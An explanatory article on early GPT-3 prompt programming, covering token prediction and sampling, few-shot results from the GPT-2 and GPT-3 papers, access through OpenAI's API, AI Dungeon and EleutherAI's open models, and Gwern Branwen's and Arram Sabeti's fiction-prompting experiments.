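# GPT-3 prompt programming and the idea of prompts as programs, 2020 to 2021

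## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, and what a prompt did

Prompt programming is the practice of writing text so that a language model carries out a task by continuing it. The name came into use in 2020 among people experimenting with GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI. Users had to find out by trial and error which prompts led to a passable poem or a correct sum. Their experiments in 2020 and 2021 produced techniques that later became common, such as getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, or describing an "AI assistant" in the prompt and letting the model write the assistant's replies. The experiments also started an argument about whether a prompt is a program in more than a loose sense.

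### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. A token is often a whole word but may be a fragment of one. OpenAI built the vocabulary for GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 reused the scheme.

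The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from this formula, where $s_i$ is the token in position $i$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that real text gets a high probability. The training text needs no labels, because each prediction can be checked against the token that actually comes next. The company Hugging Face describes GPT-2 as having learned from raw text that no human had annotated. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

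To get new text from a base model, a user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the software appends tokens one at a time. The appended text is called the completion. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "mat" with probability 0.5, "floor" with 0.3 and "roof" with 0.2 (these figures are invented). Sampling means drawing one of them at random according to those probabilities. If the draw picks "roof", the model computes new probabilities for what follows "The cat sat on the roof", and "of" might have 0.25. If the next draw picks "of", a few more might add "the old barn". A second run from the same prompt could pick "mat" instead of "roof".

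Temperature changes the odds of the draw. At temperature $T$ the software replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the three options above become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Temperature zero, by convention, means always taking the most likely token, which often works badly for prose. Stephen Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, ran a small GPT-2 this way and the text soon became confused and repetitive. A temperature of 0.8 gave better results, though he knew this only from experience and had no theory to explain it.

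Users could also see the probabilities, usually as logarithms. The log probability of "roof" in the example is ln 0.2, or about −1.61, and that of "of" is about −1.39. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the two words together have a log probability of −3.00, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05. A value near zero means that the model gave the text a high probability, and a very negative value means that it gave the text a low one. Radford and colleagues reported that when they asked GPT-2 who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it produced "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83.4%, a log probability of −0.18. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, it produced "California" with a probability of 59.2%, although Alaska is more than three times as large. The probability measures how well a continuation fits the patterns of the training text, which is related to whether it is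 true but is not the same.

The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take into account at once. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens. GPT-3's held 2,048, or about 1,400 English words at an average of 0.7 words per token. The prompt and the completion had to fit in the window together. Text outside the window had no effect on the next token.

### GPT-2 and tasks written as text

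OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved the links. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model "chameleon-like" because it picked up the style and subject of whatever text came first. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the samples were reasonable. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse, but released it that November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

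The paper was mainly about getting a language model to do tasks without training it separately for each one, rather than about producing fluent samples. Until then, a researcher who wanted a system to summarise or translate would collect thousands of solved examples and train a model on them. Radford and colleagues reasoned that ordinary writing on the web already contains such examples, as when someone quotes a French sentence and then gives the English. A model that predicts such passages well must have learned something about translation, and the right opening text might then get it to translate with no further training.

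To get summaries from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of news articles. People on internet forums put this abbreviation before a short version of a long post. The researchers let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences of its output. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.40, compared with 20.98 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.55 for the article's first three sentences. GPT-2's summaries also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

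GPT-2 was barely better than chance at summarising. Without the "TL;DR:" at the end of the article, the same procedure scored only 15.03, so those few characters raised the score by more than six points. They did this by changing what kind of text was likely to come next. For prompt programming, this improvement matters much more than the poor absolute score.

For translation, the prompt was a list of pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", ending with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The model's continuation served as the translation. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. The researchers were surprised it did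 this well, because they had tried to filter out all pages not in English and found only 10 megabytes of French left in the training text. On factual questions, GPT-2 answered correctly 4.1% of the time. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, this way of using the model was "still far from use-able."

### GPT-3 and the three kinds of prompt

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web. For comparison, OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

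The GPT-3 paper defined the terms that people still use for prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or the bare question, with no solved examples of the task. A one-shot prompt has one solved example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as the context window will hold, typically between 10 and 100. The GPT-2 paper had called its translation test zero-shot because the weights never changed, but the prompt was full of examples, so the test was few-shot by the new definitions. Brown and colleagues used the term in-context learning for any improvement that comes from text in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it had already met in training.

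Fine-tuning, the alternative to prompting, trains the model further, usually on thousands of labelled examples or more. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every later use of the fine-tuned model. A prompt affects the output only while it is in the context window, and the next user starts from the same model as before.

WebQuestions, a collection of factual questions that the model must answer with nothing to look up, shows how much examples could matter. Each question went into the prompt after the label "Q:", followed by "A:" and a blank for the model to fill. One of them asks what school Burne Hogarth established (the School of Visual Arts). With no examples GPT-3 got 14.4% right. With one it got 25.3%, and with 64 it got 41.5%, ahead of the 37.4% of an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. Other tests behaved differently, as these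 accuracy figures from Brown and colleagues show:

| Test | Smallest model, zero-shot | Smallest model, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 1.8% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 4.2% | 7.0% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA | 42.7% | 22.0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

TriviaQA also contains factual questions, yet examples added only seven points there. Brown and colleagues suggest that the wording of WebQuestions, or the style of its answers, was unusual for GPT-3, and that the examples helped it adapt. If so, GPT-3 already had the facts it needed for many of the WebQuestions items it failed zero-shot.

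The LAMBADA task is to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had often produced a word that continued the sentence well but did not end it, because nothing in the text indicated that the sentence had to stop there. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. After a series of these, GPT-3's accuracy was ten points higher than with the plain format, though with a single example it was lower. The full series cut the smallest model's score by about half, so a prompt that helped one model could hurt another.

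GPT-3 continued documents. It had not been trained as an assistant, to follow instructions or treat its input as a request. When researchers gave it the first sentence of a news story, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet, writing replies and follow-up tweets. They fixed this by putting three complete news articles before the new headline, and GPT-3 then reliably produced articles.

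The same approach could produce quite odd behaviour on demand. One prompt set the pattern with an invented word, its definition and an example sentence. It then defined another invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and left GPT-3 to write the example. GPT-3 wrote about a girl who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles."

### Was it only a bigger GPT-2?

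Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had used GPT-2 heavily and ran a bot built on it, published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had already shown that larger networks gained surprising abilities, the blogger argued, and everyone in the field knew that by 2020. Nostalgebraist was equally unimpressed by few-shot prompts. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, Nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example but almost none from further examples, which did not look like the model was learning as it went. The arithmetic tests used 50 solved sums per prompt, and Nostalgebraist found it hard to see what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine.

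Several readers objected. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that more scale would bring more general abilities, and that seeing this confirmed had some value. A commenter called dxu argued that the important new result was how few-shot performance grew with model size, and pointed to tasks on which every smaller version had failed and the largest suddenly did well. In his slides *GPT-3 as a few-shot pattern recognizer*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg also found the few-shot results far more impressive than the generated prose, though he rated the model's understanding of language, as opposed to its form, as "meh".

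The paper's results support both sides, depending on the test. On WebQuestions, the gain from examples grew from under 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in the largest, GPT-3 itself. On TriviaQA, it peaked at about 16 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and then fell to 7 in GPT-3, perhaps because the zero-shot score had jumped and left less to gain. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, but Nostalgebraist was right to complain that this average hid wide differences between tasks. Still, the gain on WebQuestions is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and the GPT-2 results had not shown how large it would be.

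Nostalgebraist later withdrew some points but stood by most of the post, and admitted having mistaken few-shot prompting for a demonstration when OpenAI meant it as a practical way to use the model. WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, was one of the tests where larger models did not seem to do better. GPT-3 had scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues reported that they had tried several phrasings without success. A commenter under the post replied that Matt Brockman had since closed half the gap by "prompt programming", which changed only the text in front of the question and not the model's weights.

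## Who could use the models: OpenAI's API, AI Dungeon and EleutherAI

In the summer of 2020, few people had the access to GPT-3 they needed to try other wordings on WiC, as Matt Brockman did. Anyone could download GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers and let approved users send text to the model through an API. People without approval could pay for AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a modified GPT-3. From 2021 they could also download smaller models that EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had modeled on GPT-3. The models and their settings differed, so a prompt that worked on one could fail on another.

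### The private beta

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, which people had to apply to join. Users sent a prompt and got back a completion, either through their own code or on a web page called the Playground, where they could set the temperature and display log probabilities. OpenAI (2020) wrote in its announcement that users could "program" the API by showing it a few examples.

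OpenAI gave several reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, and few organisations could afford to run such a large model. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back a model once it was published. Worries about misuse also limited what customers could build. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, and considered the riskiest to be those that let people generate a lot of text from any prompt. AI Dungeon, where players could type anything, was a notable exception to these limits.

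Far more people wanted to use GPT-3 than OpenAI let in. By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). A separate programme for academics also had tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI started it with a very small number of researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. A psychologist who wanted to test GPT-3's reasoning was not a priority. Much of the early prompting work therefore came from developers, writers and hobbyists who happened to get access, and they mostly published in blog posts and tweets.

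The beta was free at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* reported that users had to choose a plan from 1 October 2020. The free plan ended after three months or 100,000 tokens, whichever came first. A $100 monthly plan included 2 million tokens and charged 8 cents for each additional thousand, while a $400 monthly plan included 10 million. Synced (2020) took the details from a Reddit post by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had been testing GPT-3 since June.

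OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the completion, which made few-shot prompts expensive. A prompt that filled the 2,048-token window would use up the free allowance in 48 requests. Running such a prompt on 1,000 test questions would take about 2 million tokens, a month's allowance on the $100 plan. This was a small sum for a company but not for a hobbyist, and it's probably one reason so many early reports show a few completions instead of a success rate over hundreds of attempts.

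OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and let developers in supported countries sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021). By then it offered the Instruct Series, versions of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, as well as a library of example prompts. Someone who joined that month could type a request in plain English without learning how to get the same result from a base model.

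### How large were the engines?

OpenAI's API offered GPT-3 in four versions, called engines: ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from cheapest to most expensive. Until a price cut in September 2022, a thousand tokens cost 0.08 cents on ada and 6 cents on davinci, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. OpenAI did not disclose how many parameters each engine had, so someone whose prompt failed on curie could not tell which of the GPT-3 paper's eight models they had used. This made results harder to compare, because the benefit of examples in that paper depended heavily on model size.

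EleutherAI estimated the sizes from the engines' test scores. Brown and colleagues had published results for all eight of their models, whose sizes were known. EleutherAI had written software, the evaluation harness, that runs a language model through standard tests, and it used this to give the engines some of the same tests. It then looked for the model in the paper whose scores were closest. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, and PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks. In each cell below, the engine's accuracy comes first and the matching model's second:

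| Engine | Closest model in the GPT-3 paper | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million parameters | 51.6% / 54.3% | 43.4% / 43.6% | 70.5% / 70.2% |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4% / 63.6% | 54.5% / 54.7% | 75.5% / 75.1% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5% / 70.3% | 68.5% / 67.4% | 77.9% / 78.0% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 74.8% / 76.2% | 78.1% / 78.9% | 80.4% / 81.0% |

HellaSwag is the most useful of these tests because its scores vary the most, from 33.7% for the smallest model in the paper to 78.9% for the largest. Davinci's match with the largest model is hard to doubt, since the next model down, with 13 billion parameters, scored only 70.9%. The case for matching curie with the 6.7-billion-parameter model is a little weaker, because curie's LAMBADA score is slightly closer to that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model scored 62.8% on HellaSwag,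 and curie's score on that test is clearly closer to the 6.7-billion-parameter model's. All four engines scored lower on LAMBADA than their counterparts in the paper, which suggests that EleutherAI ran that test slightly differently.

EleutherAI called the evidence "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad, and added that OpenAI was probably still fine-tuning the engines. The scores show only that curie performed like a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a model of another size with different training could have done the same. The davinci result matters most for interpreting the experiments of 2020, because that engine produced most of the striking completions.

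### AI Dungeon as a side door

Nick Walton released AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types an action, such as opening a door, and a language model writes what happens next. The first version used GPT-2, and players had to run the code themselves through Google Colab, a service for running programs on Google's computers. Even so, Walton told Publishers Weekly that 100,000 people played it in the first week (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). He then co-founded the company Latitude to develop the game.

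In the summer of 2020, Latitude gave paying AI Dungeon players a new model called Dragon. According to the announcement, Dragon was based on GPT-3 and fine-tuned on the game's own data, after several weeks of work with OpenAI. Because Latitude had access to the API, its subscribers did not need OpenAI's approval to use the model. The game also had a "custom" setting in which players wrote their own opening instead of using a ready-made fantasy world, so they could start with an interview or a maths lesson.

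Many people used the game this way. Some got its characters to do arithmetic, and the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used it to look for common-sense questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. One Twitter user told Walton they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API.

On 2 August, Walton (2020) warned these users that the game was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" and explained how it differed from the API. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures. This made the model more likely to continue any input as an adventure, so a factual question could easily lead to an ambush.

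The game also sent GPT-3 only about the last 1,000 tokens of a session, roughly half of what it could process. Solved examples at the start of a long session dropped out, and later answers could get worse without the player knowing why. Players, unlike API users, did not know exactly what text the model had received. Latitude's software also blocked certain tokens and trimmed unfinished sentences from the output.

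When a player of AI Dungeon wrote a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first continuation, before the player had taken any action. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. GPT-3 wrote everything after that, and Walton pointed out that GPT-2 handled only a very small number of requests.

This hardly mattered for playing the game, but it could ruin an experiment. Anyone who tested a question the obvious way, by pasting it in as a custom prompt and reading the reply, was testing GPT-2. If someone else built up the same conversation one turn at a time, the final answer came from Dragon, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about GPT-3 from identical text. One subscriber complained to Walton that they had paid for the premium version specifically to get GPT-3, and asked where Latitude had disclosed the arrangement. Walton agreed to add a notice.

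A failure in AI Dungeon is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3. GPT-2 might have written the reply, the fine-tuning might have made it more like a story, or the relevant text might have fallen outside the 1,000 tokens. A success in any reply after the first shows that a model built from GPT-3 could produce that text in at least one setting. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, because players could regenerate replies without limit and posted the good ones.

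Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* describes Dragon as a 17-billion-parameter model from another company, AI21, so the label "Dragon" on an undated transcript doesn't reliably identify the model that produced it.

### EleutherAI's open models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Leahy told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that the group began as "something of a joke". According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields rather than machine learning academics. Some joined because of the waiting list for OpenAI's API. In the group's own history (EleutherAI, 2021), the contributor Shivanshu Purohit recalled being "one of the salty people" who had not been given access.

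OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI assembled its own, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. It holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. One of these, OpenWebText2, follows the Reddit-based method OpenAI had used to collect text for GPT-2.

EleutherAI also needed computers it couldn't afford. Google's TPU Research Cloud lent it TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, which it used to train two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The group considered these practice and left them on its hard drives for months. It released them on 21 March 2021 and was surprised by the public response. GPT-J-6B, also trained on TPUs, followed in June with 6 billion parameters. It was free to use, and EleutherAI reported that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and curie, OpenAI's second-best engine.

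EleutherAI trained its next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on graphics processors from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. It paid no money for them, but promised to thank CoreWeave publicly and to publish the weights, which it had planned to do anyway. The model was released in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters. It had been trained on 400 billion tokens, a third more than GPT-3 had, because the model's predictions kept improving. Phang and colleagues note that it was the largest English language model anyone could download at the time of its release.

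In early 2021, EleutherAI's founders hoped to have a model similar to GPT-3 as soon as August. A worldwide shortage of graphics processors hindered them, and their largest model had about a ninth of davinci's parameters. This difference in size limited what people could learn about prompting from the open models. On tests such as WebQuestions, examples had helped the largest GPT-3 far more than the smallest, so a prompt that relied on such gains might have no effect on GPT-J.

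In other respects, the open models suited experiments better than the API did. A downloaded model stays the same, so another person can run the same prompt on it years later, and nobody pays by the token. Some people also worked on both prompting and model building. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who wrote an early paper on prompt programming in 2021, co-authored GPT-NeoX-20B and the evaluation harness with others.

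### A better prompt against a bigger model

With GPT-J, researchers could later measure how far good prompting made up for a model's smaller size. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) observed that language models do better with open questions than with formats that restrict the answer. For example, asking who went to the park works better than stating that John went to the park and asking for "true" or "false". They therefore had the model turn each test item into an open question and then answer it.

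They did this with several different prompts per item, and the answers often disagreed. To combine the answers, the researchers used a statistical method that estimates, without knowing the right answers, how accurate each prompt is and how much its mistakes overlap with those of the others. A simple majority vote would have treated all the prompts as equally good and independent. With this procedure, GPT-J matched or beat few-shot GPT-3 on 15 of 20 tests, although GPT-3 has about 29 times as many parameters.

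The comparison is uneven because GPT-J had several carefully designed prompts for each question, while GPT-3 had an ordinary few-shot prompt. GPT-3 might well have pulled ahead again with the same treatment. But the result undermines the view that the 2020 few-shot scores showed the limit of what GPT-3 could do. If a different way of prompting could make up for a 29-fold difference in size on most of these tests, a low score from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

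### What happened to the original models

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire the original engines, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. It shut them down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which also sold access to them, planned to keep them running for existing customers until July 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. OpenAI offered two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, as replacements. It wrote in *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) that its later work would go into chat and that it had no plans to release further models for the Completions API, the part of its service that continued a text.

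OpenAI has since shut down the replacements too. Its *Deprecations* page set their shutdown for 28 September 2026 and recommended chat models such as GPT-5.4 mini instead. *OpenAI API models*, a page on the product-lifetime tracker endoflife.date, lists both replacements as ended on that date. OpenAI has also published models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but these have already been trained to follow instructions.

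People who want a base model in late 2026 therefore have to use GPT-2 or another developer's model. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are open models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Other companies have published much larger ones, including Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest base version has 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

None of these models is an exact substitute for davinci. The larger ones learned from web text collected years later, which contains a lot of chatbot dialogue and may well include the 2020 prompts and discussions of them. Even davinci-002 had this problem, since its training text ran to September 2021. EleutherAI finished the Pile by the end of 2020, so the training text of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B is closest in age to GPT-3's, but both models are far smaller than davinci.

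## Gwern's fiction and poetry experiments, June 2020

Gwern Branwen got access to OpenAI's API in June 2020 and tried GPT-3 on poems, jokes, dialogues and literary parodies. He published the results on his website as "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", the fullest early record of hands-on prompting. The page was public by 15 July, when *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to it. Branwen had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, but GPT-3 was too big for him to fine-tune and the API did not yet offer the option. He could therefore change only the prompt and the sampling settings.

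Nearly all of Branwen's samples came from davinci, the largest engine. He printed his own text in bold and did not edit GPT-3's wording, but he cut off completions that went wrong and sampled again. He also kept adding to the page for years, so some of its advice dates from after June 2020.

### Parodies that turned into reviews

The blogger Scott Alexander had asked whether a program could rewrite Harry Potter in the voice of Ernest Hemingway. Software could already redo a photograph in the style of a painting, but with text it could do little more than turn a positive product review into a negative one.

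Branwen first gave GPT-3 Wikipedia's plot summary of the first Harry Potter book and asked for the plot in Hemingway's style. GPT-3 copied the summary word for word. It then introduced a "much shorter and boring version", but this was the same summary again, followed by a joke that Hemingway would have given up by the third word.

Branwen then dropped the summary and described the style with a string of adjectives, such as "terse" and "manly". GPT-3 produced one-line reviews, most of them obscene. It then generated similar requests for other books, along with reviews of those books. One of these was a nonexistent historical novel attributed to Woodrow Wilson. When Branwen asked what would happen if Hemingway had written the book, GPT-3 produced a list of chapter titles, followed by a parody about the early days of Google and a note from the parody's supposed author.

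All of these are plausible continuations. On the web, a sentence that mentions a famous novel and a famous author's style might well introduce a joke review or an essay. Branwen's prompts didn't make it clear that the parody itself came next.

He fixed this by writing the start of the parody himself. The new prompt had a heading announcing Harry Potter parodies in the style of various famous authors, the label "By Ernest Hemingway:", and two or three sentences of parody. GPT-3 finished the passage, with lines such as "Death didn't leave him less dead than he had been a second before." Once the text contained one complete parody, GPT-3 went on to write others in the styles of Jane Austen, P. G. Wodehouse, W. B. Yeats and many more. The Austen version includes the line "a broken Harry is in want of a book".

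Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reprinted the opening of the Hemingway parody and credited it to GPT-3, but Branwen said he had written those first sentences himself.

The list also had failures. Under George Orwell's name, GPT-3 repeated the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without adding Harry. Branwen later lengthened the Hemingway example to get longer parodies, and the new Lovecraft and Kafka parodies both opened like the Hemingway example, with bad weather on Privet Drive and a Harry who felt nothing. The example showed GPT-3 what a parody looked like, but GPT-3 also copied its plot and its short, flat sentences.

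### The Tolkien frame

The parodies still needed a person to write the first few sentences. Branwen wanted a zero-shot prompt that would let a program insert any passage and any author's name and get back the passage rewritten in that author's style.

Branwen tried this by prompting GPT-3 to rewrite a passage in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien. The passage, which GPT-3 had written earlier in the manner of Dickens or Austen, tells the life of Jane Morland, an orphan from Shoreditch whose great-aunt sends her to live with a clergyman. Branwen introduced it as the original of a Tolkien parody. After it, he wrote that Tolkien had rewritten the passage as high fantasy, "keeping the same meaning", and that the result followed. If the prompt was taken literally, the rewritten passage was the most likely text to come next.

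In one completion, the orphan is Samwise, from "the shire of Hobbitshire", and his life follows Jane's fairly closely. In another, Jane lives in a platinum cage and learns the languages of dragons, which has little to do with the original. That completion then turns into an encyclopedia article about the book's sequels and the sale of its film rights.

Branwen added an instruction to the frame to keep the characters, plot and events the same. One completion then repeated the original almost word for word but replaced the clergyman with a wizard, so Jane's husband set up practice in Berkshire as "a private wizard". Branwen also tried supplying the first word or two of the rewritten version. This mostly stopped GPT-3 from inventing a new story, but made it copy more of the original. Supplying the words also defeated the purpose, since a program would not know which opening words suited the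 new version.

Branwen found this infuriating. GPT-3 did the task properly a "decent fraction of the time", so he concluded that it had the ability but that his wording didn't reliably elicit it. He gave no count, though, and many of the completions fall between a rewriting and a copy with a few nouns changed. A stricter reader might have found very few successes.

*A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021), which cites Branwen, used a better prompt. It contained several sentences, each "rewritten" to meet a different condition, and the models could then rewrite new sentences in styles that none of the examples had shown. Branwen had some success with a similar list, in which he asked for sentences to be made polite, old-timey, romantic or negative before he moved on to named authors. Varied examples show that the task is rewriting, without tying it to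 one style. But both prompts were for single sentences, which are easier to rewrite than an account of Jane Morland's whole life.

### One good poem in how many?

Branwen measured the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. He typically read a few hundred poems from the smallest GPT-2 and 50 to 100 samples from the largest. Once he had a prompt that worked with GPT-3, he needed about five, and perhaps as few as three.

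If 1% of samples are good enough, a reader must go through 100 on average to find one. If 20% are, the average is five. GPT-3 produced good enough samples between 10 and 33 times as often as the largest GPT-2, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared, and Branwen's own round figure was 20. The improvement is more impressive because the GPT-2 models had been fine-tuned on poetry and GPT-3 had not.

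The ratio measures how much work the reader has to do, not how good the best poem is or whether the model could keep up the quality over several pages. It is also weak evidence, because Branwen wrote the prompts, set the standard and judged the poems, and he knew which model had produced each one. His standard could easily have changed between 2019 and 2020 without his noticing. The figures are estimates, and they leave out the samples he generated while looking for a good prompt, such as the obscene reviews and the Google parody.

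After the Reddit user summerstay posted GPT-3 stories in the styles of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett, a commenter asked how many times one should expect to press "retry", and how many prompts needed changing first. Readers disagreed about the quality of the Gaiman story. One would have believed that Gaiman wrote it, while another thought it was at the edge of what he might write. Several thought that the Pratchett story had the right rhythm but wasn't funny.

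The blogger Arram Sabeti, who was also publishing GPT-3 stories that summer, admitted in *AI Fan Fiction* (2020) that the model produced plenty of non-sequiturs. He thought they hardly mattered because they were easy to discard. They do hardly matter to someone who just wants a good story, but a reader who sees only the good stories can't tell how often the model writes one.

### Sabeti's four story prompts

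Sabeti did run one test without picking the best results, which he published in July as *GPT-3* (2020). He invented a story title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik. Above them he put one of four introductory lines, which he ranked in advance from the one he expected to give the best writing to the one he expected to give the worst. He ran each prompt five times with the same settings:

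| Line above the title | Two of the five results |
|---|---|
| Here is an award winning short story: | A crowd gathers "like pilgrims at an altar" to see a ship; creatures crawl up through cracks in the sidewalk |
| Here is a short story: | A robber breaks the narrator's wrist with a steel bar; a poem mourns a woman taken underground |
| I wrote this short story plz enjoy: | The narrator insists that it all really happened, in 1999; monsters with a shared mind invade the streets |
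| Here is a short story from fanfiction.net: | Children dig up strange creatures that turn out to be cockroaches; a colonel defends Earth against the "Sklitchi" |

As Sabeti expected, the "award winning" stories had the most polished sentences, and the fanfiction.net stories had more spelling and grammar mistakes. A base model should behave this way, since a story on a fan fiction site is likely to have more mistakes than a prize winner. GPT-3 did not write as well as it could unless the prompt suggested that the author wrote well.

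The test is still small. Sabeti left out 4 of 24 outputs because they were not stories (one type was a copyright notice), and he judged the other 20 himself, knowing which prompt had produced each. One of the fanfiction.net openings, about a hungry hunter who hears bare feet squelching behind him, is better than some of the "award winning" ones. If Sabeti had shuffled the 20 openings and asked someone else to sort them, he would have learned whether a reader who didn't expect a difference could see one. The test is good evidence that one line can change the style and the number of mistakes, but weaker evidence that it changes the quality of the story.

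### How Branwen wrote a prompt

Branwen's main advice was to imagine that a person had already written the desired text, and to ask how the document containing it would begin. To get a simple summary of a difficult passage, for example, a user could start the prompt with "My second grader asked me what this passage means:". A parent who writes that is probably about to explain the passage in easy words.

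Branwen used the same idea in a later experiment with newer versions of GPT-3. He wanted a parody of God's speech to Job, with Steve Jobs addressing an unhappy Apple customer, but GPT-3 kept reciting the Bible. He wrote a mock-scholarly preface that summarised the whole imaginary "Book of Jobs" and ended just before the speech. GPT-3 recited less as he deleted biblical wording from the preface and added more about technology.

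When a prompt failed, Gwern looked at the completion for clues about what kind of document the prompt resembled. If GPT-3 answered "How many eyes does a horse have?" with a knock-knock joke, the prompt looked like the start of a joke and needed changing. He suggested imagining that the prompt had arrived in an email from a stranger, with no explanation. If a person could not tell whether it was a quiz, a prank or spam, there was no reason to expect GPT-3 to do better.

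Branwen also warned against irrelevant details and careless mistakes. Writers usually mention things because they matter, so a stray detail in the prompt is likely to reappear in the continuation. A prompt full of typos looks like the work of a careless writer, so the most likely continuation is more careless writing. Sabeti used this effect deliberately with "plz enjoy".

For fiction, Branwen raised the sampling temperature as high as 1 to get unexpected words. For questions with one right answer, he usually lowered it, because there was no point in sampling low-probability answers.

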